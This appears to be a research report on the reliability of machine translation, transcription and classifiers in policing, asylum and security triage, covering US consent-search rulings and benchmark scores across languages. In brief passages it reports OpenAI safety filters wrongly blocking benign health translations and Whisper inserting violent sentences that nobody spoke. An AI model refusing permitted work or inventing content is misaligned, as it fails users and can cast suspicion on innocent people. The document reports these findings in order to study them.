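A Google spokesperson told Context that each of the 133 languages Google Translate then supported met a high standard. But Katie Baumann of the translation company Multilingual Connections said her firm had put extracts of police interviews through machine translation and that "a lot of it is nonsense".

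These asylum cases are mostly about whether officials believe an applicant, but officials have also used the same tools for security vetting. In 2019 ProPublica reported that US immigration officers had instructions to use Google Translate when vetting refugees' social media accounts. An officer who checked an Arabic post this way would have been in much the same position as the Israeli police two years earlier.

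### Consent to a search through a translation app

In the United States, police can search a car without a warrant if the driver freely agrees. An officer who doesn't share a language with the driver may ask through a translation app. If the driver later says they misunderstood, a judge has to decide what the app conveyed. These rulings concern police conversations rather than message sorting, and the ones below all involve Spanish. But they are some of the few places where interpreters have examined a machine translation under oath, often with a video of the conversation.

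The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas issued the best-known ruling, *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, in June 2018. A state trooper had stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora at about 3 a.m. and typed questions into Google Translate on a laptop in the patrol car. The trooper testified that he had typed either "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" Google Translate translated the first as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* That is a literal translation, but *buscar* means "to look for", and the program translated the Spanish sentence back into English as "Can I find the car?"

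According to the trooper, Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go". The trooper then found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. Cruz-Zamora said he hadn't understood that the trooper was asking for permission. An interpreter who reviewed the video counted nine times he said he didn't understand a question. Nobody had kept a record of what the trooper typed or what the screen showed, so the court couldn't tell which question he was answering when he said "yeah". It ruled that the government had failed to prove consent, and excluded the drugs.

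As a fallback, the government argued that an officer who speaks no Spanish can't verify any translation, whether it comes from Google or a live interpreter. This is true, and it applies well beyond traffic stops, but a live interpreter can notice that the driver is confused and ask again. The trooper admitted that a live interpreter would have been more reliable, although he hadn't known one was available. The judge thought it might be reasonable to use the app for basic facts such as a name or destination, but not to get consent to an otherwise illegal search.

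A year earlier, a federal court in Texas had reached the opposite conclusion in *Salas Antuna*. The officer used almost the same words, *¿Puedo buscar?*, but also asked in English and pointed to the car, and the driver opened the boot. The court called the translation imprecise but found that the officer had reasonably relied on it.

In *United States of America v. Adan Garcia-Garcia* (Gruender, 2020), a federal appeals court upheld a search that found heroin in a bus passenger's suitcase. An investigator at a bus station in Omaha had used a phone app to ask Garcia-Garcia for permission to search his *bolsa*, or bag, and he had agreed. Garcia-Garcia argued that *bolsa* suggested his backpack, which was on the bus. His own language expert said that the word wouldn't usually mean luggage but could if someone pointed at a suitcase. Judge Gruender held that a reasonable officer would have believed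 Garcia-Garcia understood, because he had answered the app's other questions sensibly and the investigator had pointed to the luggage ticket and then to the suitcase. One of the three judges dissented.

Gestures and surroundings can make the meaning of a poor translation clear. An earlier appeals court had accepted *¿Puedo buscar su coche?* (literally "Can I look for your car?") as a request to search a car, because the officer was standing next to it and had no reason to ask permission to look for it. An analyst who reads a translated message days later doesn't have that context.

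In *United States of America v. Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), a federal judge in the Middle District of Pennsylvania described how Google Translate distorted a conversation between Ramirez-Mendoza and an officer. When she tried to explain that her boyfriend was a truck driver, the app translated this as him being "a trailer". When she said that she planned to call him, it translated "call" as "mark". It also changed a question about whether police had stopped her into one about whether she would go past the police.

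The officer then said he would like to search the car, "okay?" According to an FBI linguist's transcript, Google Translate rendered this in Spanish as a statement that he liked to search the car. Ramirez-Mendoza nodded, and the officer found fentanyl. The judge ruled that she had not consented. He described Google Translate as "a useful tool with an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error" and reasoned that a tool that generally works can still fail at a crucial moment. He still allowed the evidence, because her false identification and other signs had given the officer enough reason to search without consent.

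The government never called the FBI linguist to testify, so the judge refused to assume that the human translation was accurate either. Without testimony from a Spanish speaker, he also saw no proof that *registrar*, the verb the app seemed to have used, meant "to search". It is an ordinary Spanish verb for searching a car or a suitcase, so the app's translation of that word was probably right.

In 2021 a Pennsylvania state court excluded about 39 pounds of marijuana from evidence. A trooper had asked through Google Translate whether he could "see" a driver's luggage, then pointed at a bag for the driver to open. The app had left many of the driver's answers untranslated and turned some long ones into nonsense, such as "the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper had a Spanish consent form in his car but didn't use it, which Judge Dubow (2021) treated as critical in *Commonwealth of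 Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*. A smaller panel of the same court had reached the opposite result in 2020 on the same evidence, so even judges with a recording can disagree about whether a conversation through an app worked.

In the most recent ruling, *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (Griffin, 2025), a federal appeals court upheld a search in Kentucky. A trooper typed short, direct questions into Google Translate, and the driver nodded when asked for permission to search. The driver's lawyers produced screenshots in which the program translated "search" with a Spanish word for "register", but they had no evidence that it had done so during the stop. The trooper testified that when Spanish speakers misunderstand the app, their confusion is obvious. This is doubtful as a general rule, because people don't always know when they have misunderstood a fluent sentence.

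| Ruling | Request in Spanish | Valid consent? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Salas Antuna* (2017) | "May I look for?" | Yes | Allowed |
| *Cruz-Zamora* (2018) | Probably "Can I look for the car?" | No | Excluded |
| *Garcia-Garcia* (2020) | To search a *bolsa* | Yes | Allowed |
| *Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021) | Probably a statement, not a question | No | Allowed on other grounds |
| *Carmenates* (2021) | To "see" the luggage | No | Excluded |
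| *Ceja-Torres* (2025) | Exact wording not in the opinion | Yes | Allowed |

Courts ask whether the driver agreed freely and, in some cases, whether a reasonable officer would have thought so, so the split does not mean that the app worked in half of these stops. A court can find consent despite a bad translation if the driver opens the boot. It can also reject consent after a good translation if nobody can show what was on the screen. The losing cases all involved visible confusion and an officer who didn't use a more reliable option that was available.

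Avoiding translation apps does not solve the problem either. Osowik (2025), in *State v. Arce*, upheld the exclusion of evidence from a stop in Ohio in which the officer did not use a translation app. The driver held out his phone several times so that someone on the line could interpret, but the officer refused and continued in English.

### How the errors happened

The cases differ in how the meaning changed and in why nobody stopped the error sooner.

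| Mechanism | Example | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | Kurdish "brother" read as Arabic "commander" | A reader who can tell Kurdish from Arabic |
| Wrong word or meaning | "Payment" as a grenade launcher's grip; *mi jefe* as "my boss"; *buscar* for "search"; "good morning" as "attack them" | A reader of the original who knows everyday speech |
| Changed pronoun | "I" as "we" in an asylum statement | A line-by-line comparison with the original |
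| Lost context | A school exam list in suspects' files | Opening the whole document |
| No check | The "good morning" arrest; Carlos's application | Any competent reader of both languages |

Wrong meanings are the most common failure. In most of these cases the program produced a meaning that a dictionary would support, so more vocabulary would not have helped. The correct translation depended on who was talking and about what, which a single message often doesn't show.

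The changed pronoun is probably the hardest error to spot in the English text alone, because "We hid in the house" reads as naturally as "I hid in the house".

In three of the security cases, the context made the mistranslation more convincing. "Commander" was plausible in an address book from a terrorist camp, as were "attack them" under a picture of a bulldozer and a launcher grip in a wartime intercept. People tend to question translations that seem out of place, but a threatening translation seldom seems out of place in security work. This problem is likely to be common in triage because the messages that reach an analyst have usually attracted some suspicion already.

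The "no check" row differs from the others because a missing check lets an error through rather than creating it. The label also applies to fewer cases than it seems to, since the army had a checker for the "payment" call and a judge examined the asylum statement closely. However, the judge was comparing two English texts, which could not have revealed the original pronoun however carefully they were read.

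### Why these cases give no error rate

A well-documented case proves that a kind of failure can happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many translations the same systems got right. Facebook's software was translating an enormous number of posts in 2017, so we can infer almost nothing about its accuracy in Arabic from one arrest.

The cases are also far from a random sample. Each came to light because somebody who knew the language saw the original: the arrested man, an FBI translator, an aid group, an officer who happened to be in the room. Aref had a lawyer who challenged the evidence and a judge who ordered its release. People without such help may never learn that a translation was the problem, and the public is even less likely to hear about it. But reporters and advocacy groups look for striking failures and have no reason to write about the thousands of routine translations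 that went well. The first bias makes failures seem rarer than they are and the second makes them seem more common, and the cases don't show which is stronger.

In nearly all of the cases, harmless people came under suspicion or lost credibility. The list includes no missed threats, but these seldom come to light, so their absence doesn't show that they are rare.

These cases are also a poor measure of today's systems. Aref's case involved human translators, and the Facebook arrest, the Kansas traffic stop and the Pashto and Portuguese asylum cases all happened before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. A current language model might well handle *mi jefe* correctly, particularly if it could see the rest of the woman's statement.

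There is much less public evidence of failures by language models in 2025 and 2026. The Associated Press found that the Israeli army had made heavy use of OpenAI's models and of transcription and translation tools, and noted that OpenAI's speech recogniser can add words that nobody said. But it didn't identify the software behind the "payment" error. In a law review article, Browning (2026) warns that immigration lawyers who rely on generative AI without checking its output expose clients to faulty translations in asylum, visa and deportation cases. This warning is a reason to expect more such errors, but it doesn't establish how many have occurred.

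Newer systems also write more smoothly, so officers may no longer get warnings like the nonsense about trailers and coats.

### The cost of leaving messages untranslated

Agencies that refuse to use machine translation risk leaving material unreviewed, because they collect far more than their linguists can read or hear. In a 2004 audit, the US Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had left more than 120,000 hours of audio in languages associated with terrorism unreviewed since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of the bureau's computers had so little storage that they could delete old recordings before a linguist had heard them.

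The FBI hired more linguists but also kept collecting audio. In a 2009 audit, the inspector general found that the bureau had not reviewed about a quarter of the 4.8 million hours it had collected between 2003 and 2008, or roughly 1.2 million hours. If one linguist could review 1,500 hours a year, which is a generous estimate, 800 linguists working on nothing else would need a full year to clear the backlog.

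The audits measure how many hours of recordings were waiting to be heard, not how many threats they contained, so they don't provide a miss rate either. Most recordings contain nothing of interest, and linguists presumably start with the ones that look most urgent, but they have to choose without knowing what people say in the rest.

Asylum offices and aid groups face a similar shortage of translators. Andrew Deck, who wrote the Rest of World article, told PBS News Hour that the United States had a backlog of 1.6 million asylum applications in December 2022. Tarjimly, a non-profit that connects refugees with volunteer translators, saw requests for Afghan languages rise fourfold that year. An applicant who waits months for a human translator may miss a deadline or stay in detention longer.

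A machine translation can therefore be useful even when it isn't good enough to act on. Software that gave the FBI's linguists a rough idea of what was in those 1.2 million hours of recordings could have helped them choose which to hear first. The Israeli police could have treated Facebook's translation as a reason to show the post to an Arabic speaker. How much such a first pass helps depends on how often the software is right in each language, which an agency needs to measure by testing it on many messages with known answers.

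## Benchmark tests of language identification, translation and transcription

A benchmark is a public test with known answers, so unlike a collection of bad cases, it gives an error rate. Researchers have tested language models on benchmarks for most steps of a triage chain, some of them in hundreds of languages. But the test material is mostly encyclopedia sentences, health information and other careful prose, and very little of it resembles personal messages such as voice notes. An agency would probably get worse results on real messages than the scores below suggest, and the differences between languages are more informative than the scores themselves.

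### Identifying the language

In the Aref case, a person mistook Kurdish for Arabic. Language models often make similar mistakes with African languages. In their October 2026 report for the research group Masakhane, Azime and colleagues give results by region for Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models correctly identified the language of 62.9% to 80.0% of sentences in African languages, depending on the model, compared with 94.2% to 98.4% for the languages of western, northern and southern Europe.

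These figures are older than the report. They come from *mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025), which tested models released in 2024 and early 2025 on Wikipedia sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared a later model, GPT-5, with GlotLID, a specialised program that only identifies languages and needs far less computing power. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100. A system's F1 score for a language falls if it misses texts in that language or labels texts in other languages as that language.

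| System | 76 widely supported languages | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5 | 91.8 | 66.6 |
| GlotLID | 93.5 | 90.6 |

GPT-5 nearly matched GlotLID on the widely supported languages but was 24 points behind on the African ones. An agency should probably leave language identification to a specialised program, even if a language model does everything else.

GlotLID's own score somewhat overstates its accuracy, because for many rare languages both its training text and some of the test text came from the Bible. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also built a harder test from ordinary web pages, with labels from native speakers in 109 languages. GlotLID scored 68.6 on the languages it covers in this test, compared with 96.5 on clean translated sentences. The two tests include different languages, so messy text may not explain the whole drop. Phone messages are probably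 harder still, because they are often shorter than the lines in the web test, which averaged 215 characters. The team also removed lines of fewer than 10 characters, which would exclude a message such as "ok bukra".

Some errors are unavoidable because the correct label is unclear. When volunteers labelled the same line differently, more than half of the disagreements were between two kinds of Arabic. Many short sentences are equally natural in Egyptian and Levantine Arabic, so sending a doubtful message to someone who knows several dialects may be more useful than forcing the software to choose one.

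Adding a language to an identification program may require little data. *What Language is This?* (2026) describes a method that was 69% accurate with five example texts per language, 89% with 25 and 93% with 50. The researchers simulated scarce data by using small samples of larger datasets. A dialect without standard spelling might need more examples, but an agency could collect a few hundred.

Models do worse on speech. In tests by Beyene and colleagues, GPT-4o Audio correctly identified the language in 56.6% of African recordings, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 68.5%. Both scored about 85% for western, northern and southern Europe. A specialised program again did better, beating Gemini by more than 10 percentage points across all 102 languages.

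### Transcribing speech

Beyene and colleagues also measured transcription by character error rate, the number of characters a model adds, drops or changes for every 100 in the correct transcript, so a lower rate is better.

| Region | GPT-4o Audio | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 12.4 | 7.3 |
| Western and central Asia | 27.2 | 6.7 |
| South Asia | 35.1 | 7.7 |
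| Americas and Oceania (mostly indigenous languages) | 31.7 | 19.5 |
| Africa | 60.1 | 18.0 |

The choice of model mattered as much as the region. Gemini transcribed the languages of western and central Asia slightly better than those of western Europe, while GPT-4o Audio made about four times as many errors as Gemini on the Asian languages. GPT-4o Audio's transcripts of African languages would have been close to useless. An agency that reads "AI can now transcribe Somali" therefore needs to check which model was tested.

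Even Gemini's error rate for Africa means about six wrong characters in a 35-character sentence. Human readers and translation models can often correct that many errors, but the model does so by guessing, and in the wedding example a single wrong letter made the message mention guards.

The test was also easier than transcribing real phone calls. Speakers read Wikipedia sentences aloud, without slang, interruptions or background noise, and the researchers told each model which language it was about to hear. If Gemini had identified the languages itself, nearly a third of the African recordings would have gone to transcription with the wrong label.

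Qwen 2 Audio, an older open model, made 113.7 errors per 100 characters when transcribing South Asian languages. A rate above 100 means that some of the transcribed text matched nothing in the recordings.

### Translating into English

*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test for a translate-first chain. It covers Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five language models, tested on 2,100 sentences, mostly about health and the COVID-19 pandemic, in 36 languages. The systems translated to and from English, but triage mainly needs translation into English.

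The table gives their 2026 chrF++ scores for translation into English. chrF++ ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a human one.

| Language | Google Translate | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 73.6 |
| Arabic | 69.2 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 66.5 |
| Pashto | 65.9 | 65.0 | 64.7 | 59.0 |
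| Somali | 59.4 | 59.1 | 59.0 | 49.3 |
| Kurdish (Sorani) | 57.1 | 49.5 | 60.7 | 53.4 |
| Tigrinya (Ethiopian) | 53.7 | 56.8 | 56.2 | 47.8 |
| Dinka | 33.6 | 18.7 | 30.7 | Not supported |

Bansal and colleagues call a translation system usable for a language if it scores above 45 on chrF++ and above 30 on BLEU, an older measure of shared word sequences. They separately examined 19 languages that aid groups had prioritized, most of them low-resource. Gemini was usable for translating 13 of these into English, Google and Microsoft for 12 each, GPT-5.4 for 10 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 6. No system was usable for translating from Dinka, Kanuri, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Fulfulde or Eritrean Tigrinya. An agency with millions of messages to translate might well choose a small, cheap model such as Gemini Flash-Lite or Claude Haiku. The table shows that this choice reduces translation quality only a little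 for Spanish but can reduce it a lot for Somali.

"Usable" here means that a reader can probably understand the text, not that the text is accurate. If a system turns "we won't bring it" into "we will bring it", nearly all the characters still match and the score barely changes. These tests can therefore show that a system fails in Dinka, but not how often it reverses the meaning of a sentence in Pashto.

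Translation quality can also fall without warning. Google's chrF++ score for Somali-to-English translation was 57.5 in 2023, 37.1 in 2025 and 59.4 in 2026. An agency that tested the service in 2023 and kept using it without retesting would have received much worse translations in 2025.

Safety filters also caused problems, as they did in Meta's study of toxic text. OpenAI's filters wrongly blocked some translations, even though these sentences were about health. A triage system should send a blocked message to a person instead of treating the blank output as harmless.

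### The MQM score and the *Lost in Translation* benchmark

Translation researchers often grade quality with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which a judge marks each error in a translation and subtracts points according to how serious it is. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) uses a version that subtracts 1 point for a minor error such as awkward wording, 5 for a major error that changes the meaning, and 25 for a critical error such as a hallucination or a complete loss of meaning. A perfect translation scores 100, a very bad one can score below zero, and the usual pass mark is 80.

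These penalties suit general translation better than triage. A single critical error fails a text, but a text with one major error still scores 95. Whether a dropped "not" counts as major or critical depends on the judge, even though the omission could reverse the meaning of a message about an attack.

Skorobogat and colleagues published their Lost in Translation benchmark in April 2026. A model translates an English text through four languages in sequence and then back into English. One of the two low-resource sequences goes through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the other through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then compares the final English with the original, so the benchmark doesn't need a human translation into every language or a judge who can read Guarani.

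The test used 200 texts and eight sequences. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best by a wide margin on all three measures the paper reports.

| Measure | Gemini 3 Flash, high-resource | Gemini 3 Flash, low-resource | Next best model, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall score (0–100) | 93.0 | 79.4 | 64.4 (Qwen3.5-397B) |
| Average MQM score | 91.0 | 75.4 | 43.7 (Qwen3.5-397B) |
| Texts with an MQM score of at least 80 | 97.0% | 59.2% | 32.0% (Gemma 4 31B) |

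On the judge's overall score, Gemini seems to lose only a little quality in low-resource languages, but the last row shows that four in ten of the same translations failed. An agency acts on individual messages, so the failure rate is more useful to it than an average. "Next best" also has a limited meaning, because most of the models tested were open and the test did not include the main commercial models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

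Each text in this test went through five translations, so errors accumulated. If every step were equally likely to ruin a text, a final pass rate of 59% would mean that about 90% of texts survived each step. The 90% figure is only a rough estimate, since the step from Spanish to Guarani is surely harder than the one from Portuguese.

A round trip from English also tests a model's ability to write the low-resource language, which triage hardly uses. In a round trip through Guarani, the model has to write Guarani with the right word forms and spelling, then read it back. An agency that receives a message in Guarani only needs the model to read it and write English. That is easier because the model can work out an unfamiliar word from its context and was trained on an enormous amount of English. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 65.0 from Pashto into English but 41.5 from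 English into Pashto. Scores for two output languages aren't strictly comparable, but nearly all of the low-resource languages showed the same pattern.

Lost in Translation therefore probably makes models look worse at triage than they are. It also has a bias that makes them look better, because all its texts were first written in English and so contain none of the local names, spellings and allusions of a message from one Guarani speaker to another.

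The results by type of text are more relevant to chat messages. Across all models and sequences, 61.5% of the texts that tested basic meaning passed, but only 30.8% of informal texts with slang and idioms did. Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate fell much less, from 87.5% to 80.3%.

### How far to trust automatic scores

Most of the translation scores above come from software that compares a translation with a reference translation. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) checked such scores against the opinions of speakers of two West African languages. Hausa has about 58 million speakers and Fongbe, a language of Benin, about 2.3 million. Three raters for each language used a scale from 1 to 5 to grade 50 sentences that models had translated from English.

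Speakers rated the Hausa translations mostly good, with averages of 4.46 for GPT-4o Mini, 4.19 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Fongbe, Gemini came first with only 2.20. Claude and GPT-4o Mini, the top-rated model in Hausa, scored just above 1, the lowest possible grade. These tests again measure writing, so the models may read Fongbe better than they write it.

The automatic scores correctly showed the large difference between the languages, with BLEU two to three times higher for the best Hausa system than for the best Fongbe one. They were less reliable for choosing between systems. All five metrics ranked Claude first for Hausa, while the raters preferred GPT-4o Mini. The paper reports perfect agreement between raters and BLEU for Fongbe, but its rankings put the second and third systems in opposite orders. Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence of BLEU's reliability,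 because there were only three systems and the bottom two were almost tied.

Metrics that use a neural network to compare meanings failed more badly, because these networks haven't learned the rarest languages. COMET gave its highest Fongbe score to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose output was so poor that the researchers didn't ask anyone to rate it. BERTScore relies on a language model that treats almost any two Fongbe texts as nearly identical, so it gave good and bad translations similar scores.

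The reference translations can also be wrong. The researchers checked 50 of the Fongbe references, which came from the web, and rated their quality 2.94 out of 5 on average. One was in Chinese, so even a perfect translation of that sentence would have scored close to zero.

Poor reference translations may explain why the Hausa systems had BLEU scores of only about 14 to 16. In the guide Bansal and colleagues used to set their threshold of 30, a score between 10 and 19 means the gist is hard to get. Yet Hausa speakers rated two of these systems above 4 out of 5, so the threshold may be too strict for some languages. Bansal and colleagues reached a similar view after a small check with human readers and said they might lower it.

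Adjovi and colleagues recommend at least 2,500 sentences for ranking translation systems by automatic scores, because scores on a sample of 1,000 put the wrong system first for Hausa. An agency that only wants to know whether a system works at all needs far fewer, as long as a speaker of the language reads them. Fifty sentences were enough to show that the Fongbe output was unusable.

### Understanding messages without translation

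The relevant tests for direct classification are those of language understanding. AfroBench-Lite has seven tasks in English and 14 African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Oromo and Wolof. Azime and colleagues report these scores for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

| Task | English | African languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a speaker wants | 87.8 | 84.4 |
| Naming the topic | 89.7 | 84.8 |
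| Inference | 88.5 | 67.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| General knowledge | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 |
| Translation | 73.1 | 47.3 |
| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 |

GPT-4.1 could name the topic of a sentence almost as well in African languages as in English. The gap was much larger on inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing on inference would score about 33.

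Triage requires identifying both a message's topic and what the sender means. A model that classifies topics well will identify a Hausa message as being about weapons. To decide whether the message is a threat, the model must also determine whether the sender plans to use them, fears someone who does, or is describing a film. If performance on real messages follows the same pattern as on these tests, a system could be fairly good at finding messages on alarming subjects but much worse at clearing the harmless ones.

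The average in the last row is a poor summary for this purpose because it includes mathematics and general knowledge. Skorobogat and colleagues found that popular multilingual benchmarks measure these abilities more than language ability. Model rankings on MT-AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems in many languages, had a correlation of 0.94 with rankings on similar problems in English. Rankings on INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge, had a correlation of 0.83 with rankings on an English knowledge test. Neither benchmark predicted which models people preferred when using them in languages other than English.

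All of a large Qwen model's errors on mathematics problems in French, Russian and Thai were errors of reasoning rather than comprehension. In Bengali and Chinese, more than 96% of its errors on INCLUDE came from missing factual knowledge. A company can therefore raise its model's "multilingual" score by improving the model's mathematics, and a buyer could mistake the higher score for progress in Bengali.

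This evidence is only suggestive. The correlations cover just six versions of three models. The user ratings cover seven languages, all major ones such as German and Japanese, so they can't show which benchmark best predicts performance in Somali.

On the four tasks other than mathematics, general knowledge and translation, GPT-4.1 averages 85.0 in English and 75.4 in the African languages. That gap of about 10 points is a better estimate for triage than the 14 points in the table, although none of the four tasks involves threats.

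### Errors that make a harmless message sound threatening

The worst errors for the person who sent a message are those that make it sound threatening, as when "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them". Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, became known for sometimes inserting whole sentences that nobody had spoken, some of them violent, into transcripts of ordinary English recordings.

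The newer transcription tests don't measure how often models still invent text. An invented "I will kill him" adds as much to the character error rate as 15 scattered one-letter spelling mistakes.

*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a project to translate 1,600 languages, provides a more direct measurement for translation. The researchers tested four systems, including Google's Gemma 3 27B, for added toxicity, meaning that a translation is more abusive or hateful than its source. They used software to score the toxicity of both texts and flagged a translation if its score was clearly higher. In 207 languages, they flagged fewer than 1.5% of each system's translations. They concluded that none of the systems added toxicity to a meaningful extent.

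This is reassuring for most uses of translation but less so for triage, where a one percent rate would still affect 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless messages. A measure of added toxicity can also miss translation errors that make a message seem threatening. It would have missed both "Commander Yasin" and the remark about the grip of a grenade launcher, because neither is toxic. The software has to classify the source text as well as the translation, so it may be least accurate in the languages where mistranslation is most likely.

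Hallucinated content may be threatening, harmless or odd. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) looked for hallucinations in answers to questions about a given text in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. They trained software to mark the words in each answer that the text did not support. Up to 60% of answers from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, contained at least one hallucination, and the rate was highest in Icelandic. Larger models hallucinated less often, but hallucination remained more common in the languages with fewer resources.

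The task was question answering, which is closer to summarizing than to translation because the model has to stick to a given text. The result is therefore a reason for caution about one-line summaries like those on the ICE tip line. However, Qwen3-0.6B is very small, and an agency would have little reason to use it for such summaries.

Bansal and colleagues also found hallucinations in translations from English into languages such as Dinka, where language models scored lowest. But none of these tests measures how often the whole chain makes a harmless message sound like a threat.

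### Whether the gap is narrowing

Several of the tests include an older and a newer model from the same company, and in all of them the newer model had a smaller gap between well-resourced and low-resource languages.

| Test | Models | Well-resourced languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification (F1) | GPT-4o, then GPT-5 | 89.0 to 91.8 | African: 57.3 to 66.6 |
| Translation into English (chrF++) | GPT-4o, then GPT-5.4 | Spanish: 74.1 to 74.9 | Somali: 53.9 to 59.1 |
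| AfroBench-Lite (average) | Gemma 2 27B, then Gemma 3 27B | English: 80.6 to 79.5 | African: 43.5 to 52.6 |
| Lost in Translation (texts that passed) | Gemma 3 27B, then Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% to 89.0% | 1.0% to 32.0% |

Part of the reason is that models had little room left to improve in Spanish or English. But some of the gains are also large in absolute terms. The score for translating Ethiopian Tigrinya into English rose from 36.6 with GPT-4o to 56.8 with GPT-5.4. An agency that tested GPT-4o would have ruled out machine translation for Tigrinya speakers, and that conclusion was out of date by 2026.

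Smaller versions of a model don't always improve as the larger ones do. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o-mini at identifying African languages but worse on the widely supported ones, scoring 76.4 compared with GPT-4o-mini's 81.0. Google Translate and Microsoft Translator, which started with higher scores in many low-resource languages, have also improved less evenly. Microsoft's score for Khmer into English rose from 53.7 in 2023 to 60.7 in 2026, but Google's scores for most major languages fell slightly between 2025 and 2026.

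Progress has also been uneven among low-resource languages. Gemma's improvement on Lost in Translation came almost entirely from the African sequence, where its pass rate rose from 2% to 60%, compared with a rise from 0% to 4% on the sequence with Quechua and Guarani. GPT-5.4 translated Lingala into English only slightly better than GPT-4o had, and its Dinka was still far below the level that Bansal and colleagues consider usable.

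The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2026. Models have been improving fast, so later ones have probably narrowed the gap further, at least for languages such as Amharic and Somali that have a moderate amount of text online. An agency can't assume the same for Dinka or Fongbe without testing, because good results in one low-resource language have been a poor predictor of results in another.

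## Controlled tests of how well models recognise harmful messages across languages

The benchmark results suggest that models recognise a message's topic more easily than what its sender means. To test the latter more directly, researchers have given classifiers messages already labelled harmful or harmless and counted how many harmful ones they missed and how many harmless ones they flagged. Most of these tests use hate speech, which is abuse of people for their religion, nationality or other group membership. One uses posts from cybercrime forums, which are closer to what a security agency reads.

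### How a contrast test works

The sentence "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" contains every word of "Immigrants are scum", but its writer is condemning the insult. A system that reacts to alarming words will flag both sentences, while one that recognises the difference will flag only the one that insults immigrants. An ordinary test set often can't distinguish the two kinds of system, because most of its hateful posts contain hateful words and most of its harmless posts don't.

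Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, the best-known test of this kind. They interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, some of whom complained that moderation systems flag users who quote abuse to criticise it. The test has 3,728 short English sentences in 29 groups, of which 18 contain different forms of hate and 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble it.

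The researchers ran the sentences through two commercial moderation services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, in December 2020 and January 2021. The table shows the share of sentences each service classified correctly.

| Type of sentence | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless sentences | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Direct threats against a group | 100% | 4.5% |
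| Hate that the writer quotes in order to condemn it | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 3.8% | 96.2% |

Perspective caught every direct threat, but it also flagged nearly every sentence like "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja had a much lower false alarm rate, about 13%, mostly because it flagged so little, and it missed 91% of the hateful sentences. Both services may have changed in the years since, but tests of newer systems show the same two patterns of flagging harmless sentences and missing hateful ones.

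HateCheck's labels don't perfectly suit security work. HateCheck labels "I will hurt you" as harmless because it threatens a person and not a group, but a police force would want to see it.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten more languages, with 27 groups of sentences in each language except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out slurs that a community has reclaimed, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent.

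### Five open systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues used both HateCheck suites to test five systems that anyone can download. One was a list of offensive words, and another was a toxicity classifier, a fairly small model trained on labelled comments. The other three were guard models: two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and PolyGuard, with 7 billion.

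The researchers chose a hard comparison, between implicit hate and harmless look-alikes. The hateful sentences all expressed contempt for a group without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. HateCheck's English examples include the statement that a group belongs in a zoo. The look-alikes included quoted hate, negated hate and neutral mentions of a group. Each language had about 140 implicit hateful sentences and about 900 look-alikes, but in most languages the researchers tested the guard models on only a sample of the look-alikes.

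The main measure was AUC, which measures how well a system ranks hateful sentences above harmless ones (0.5 is guessing). Sabadin and colleagues compared the systems against the native speakers who had labelled the same sentences when the suites were made. The speakers' score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences that a person labels correctly. Balanced accuracy equals AUC for yes-or-no answers, so the scores are comparable. The comparison slightly favours the machines, because AUC is based on a system's whole ranking, while a person had to give one answer for each sentence.

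| Language | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Small Qwen3Guard | Larger Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mandarin | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
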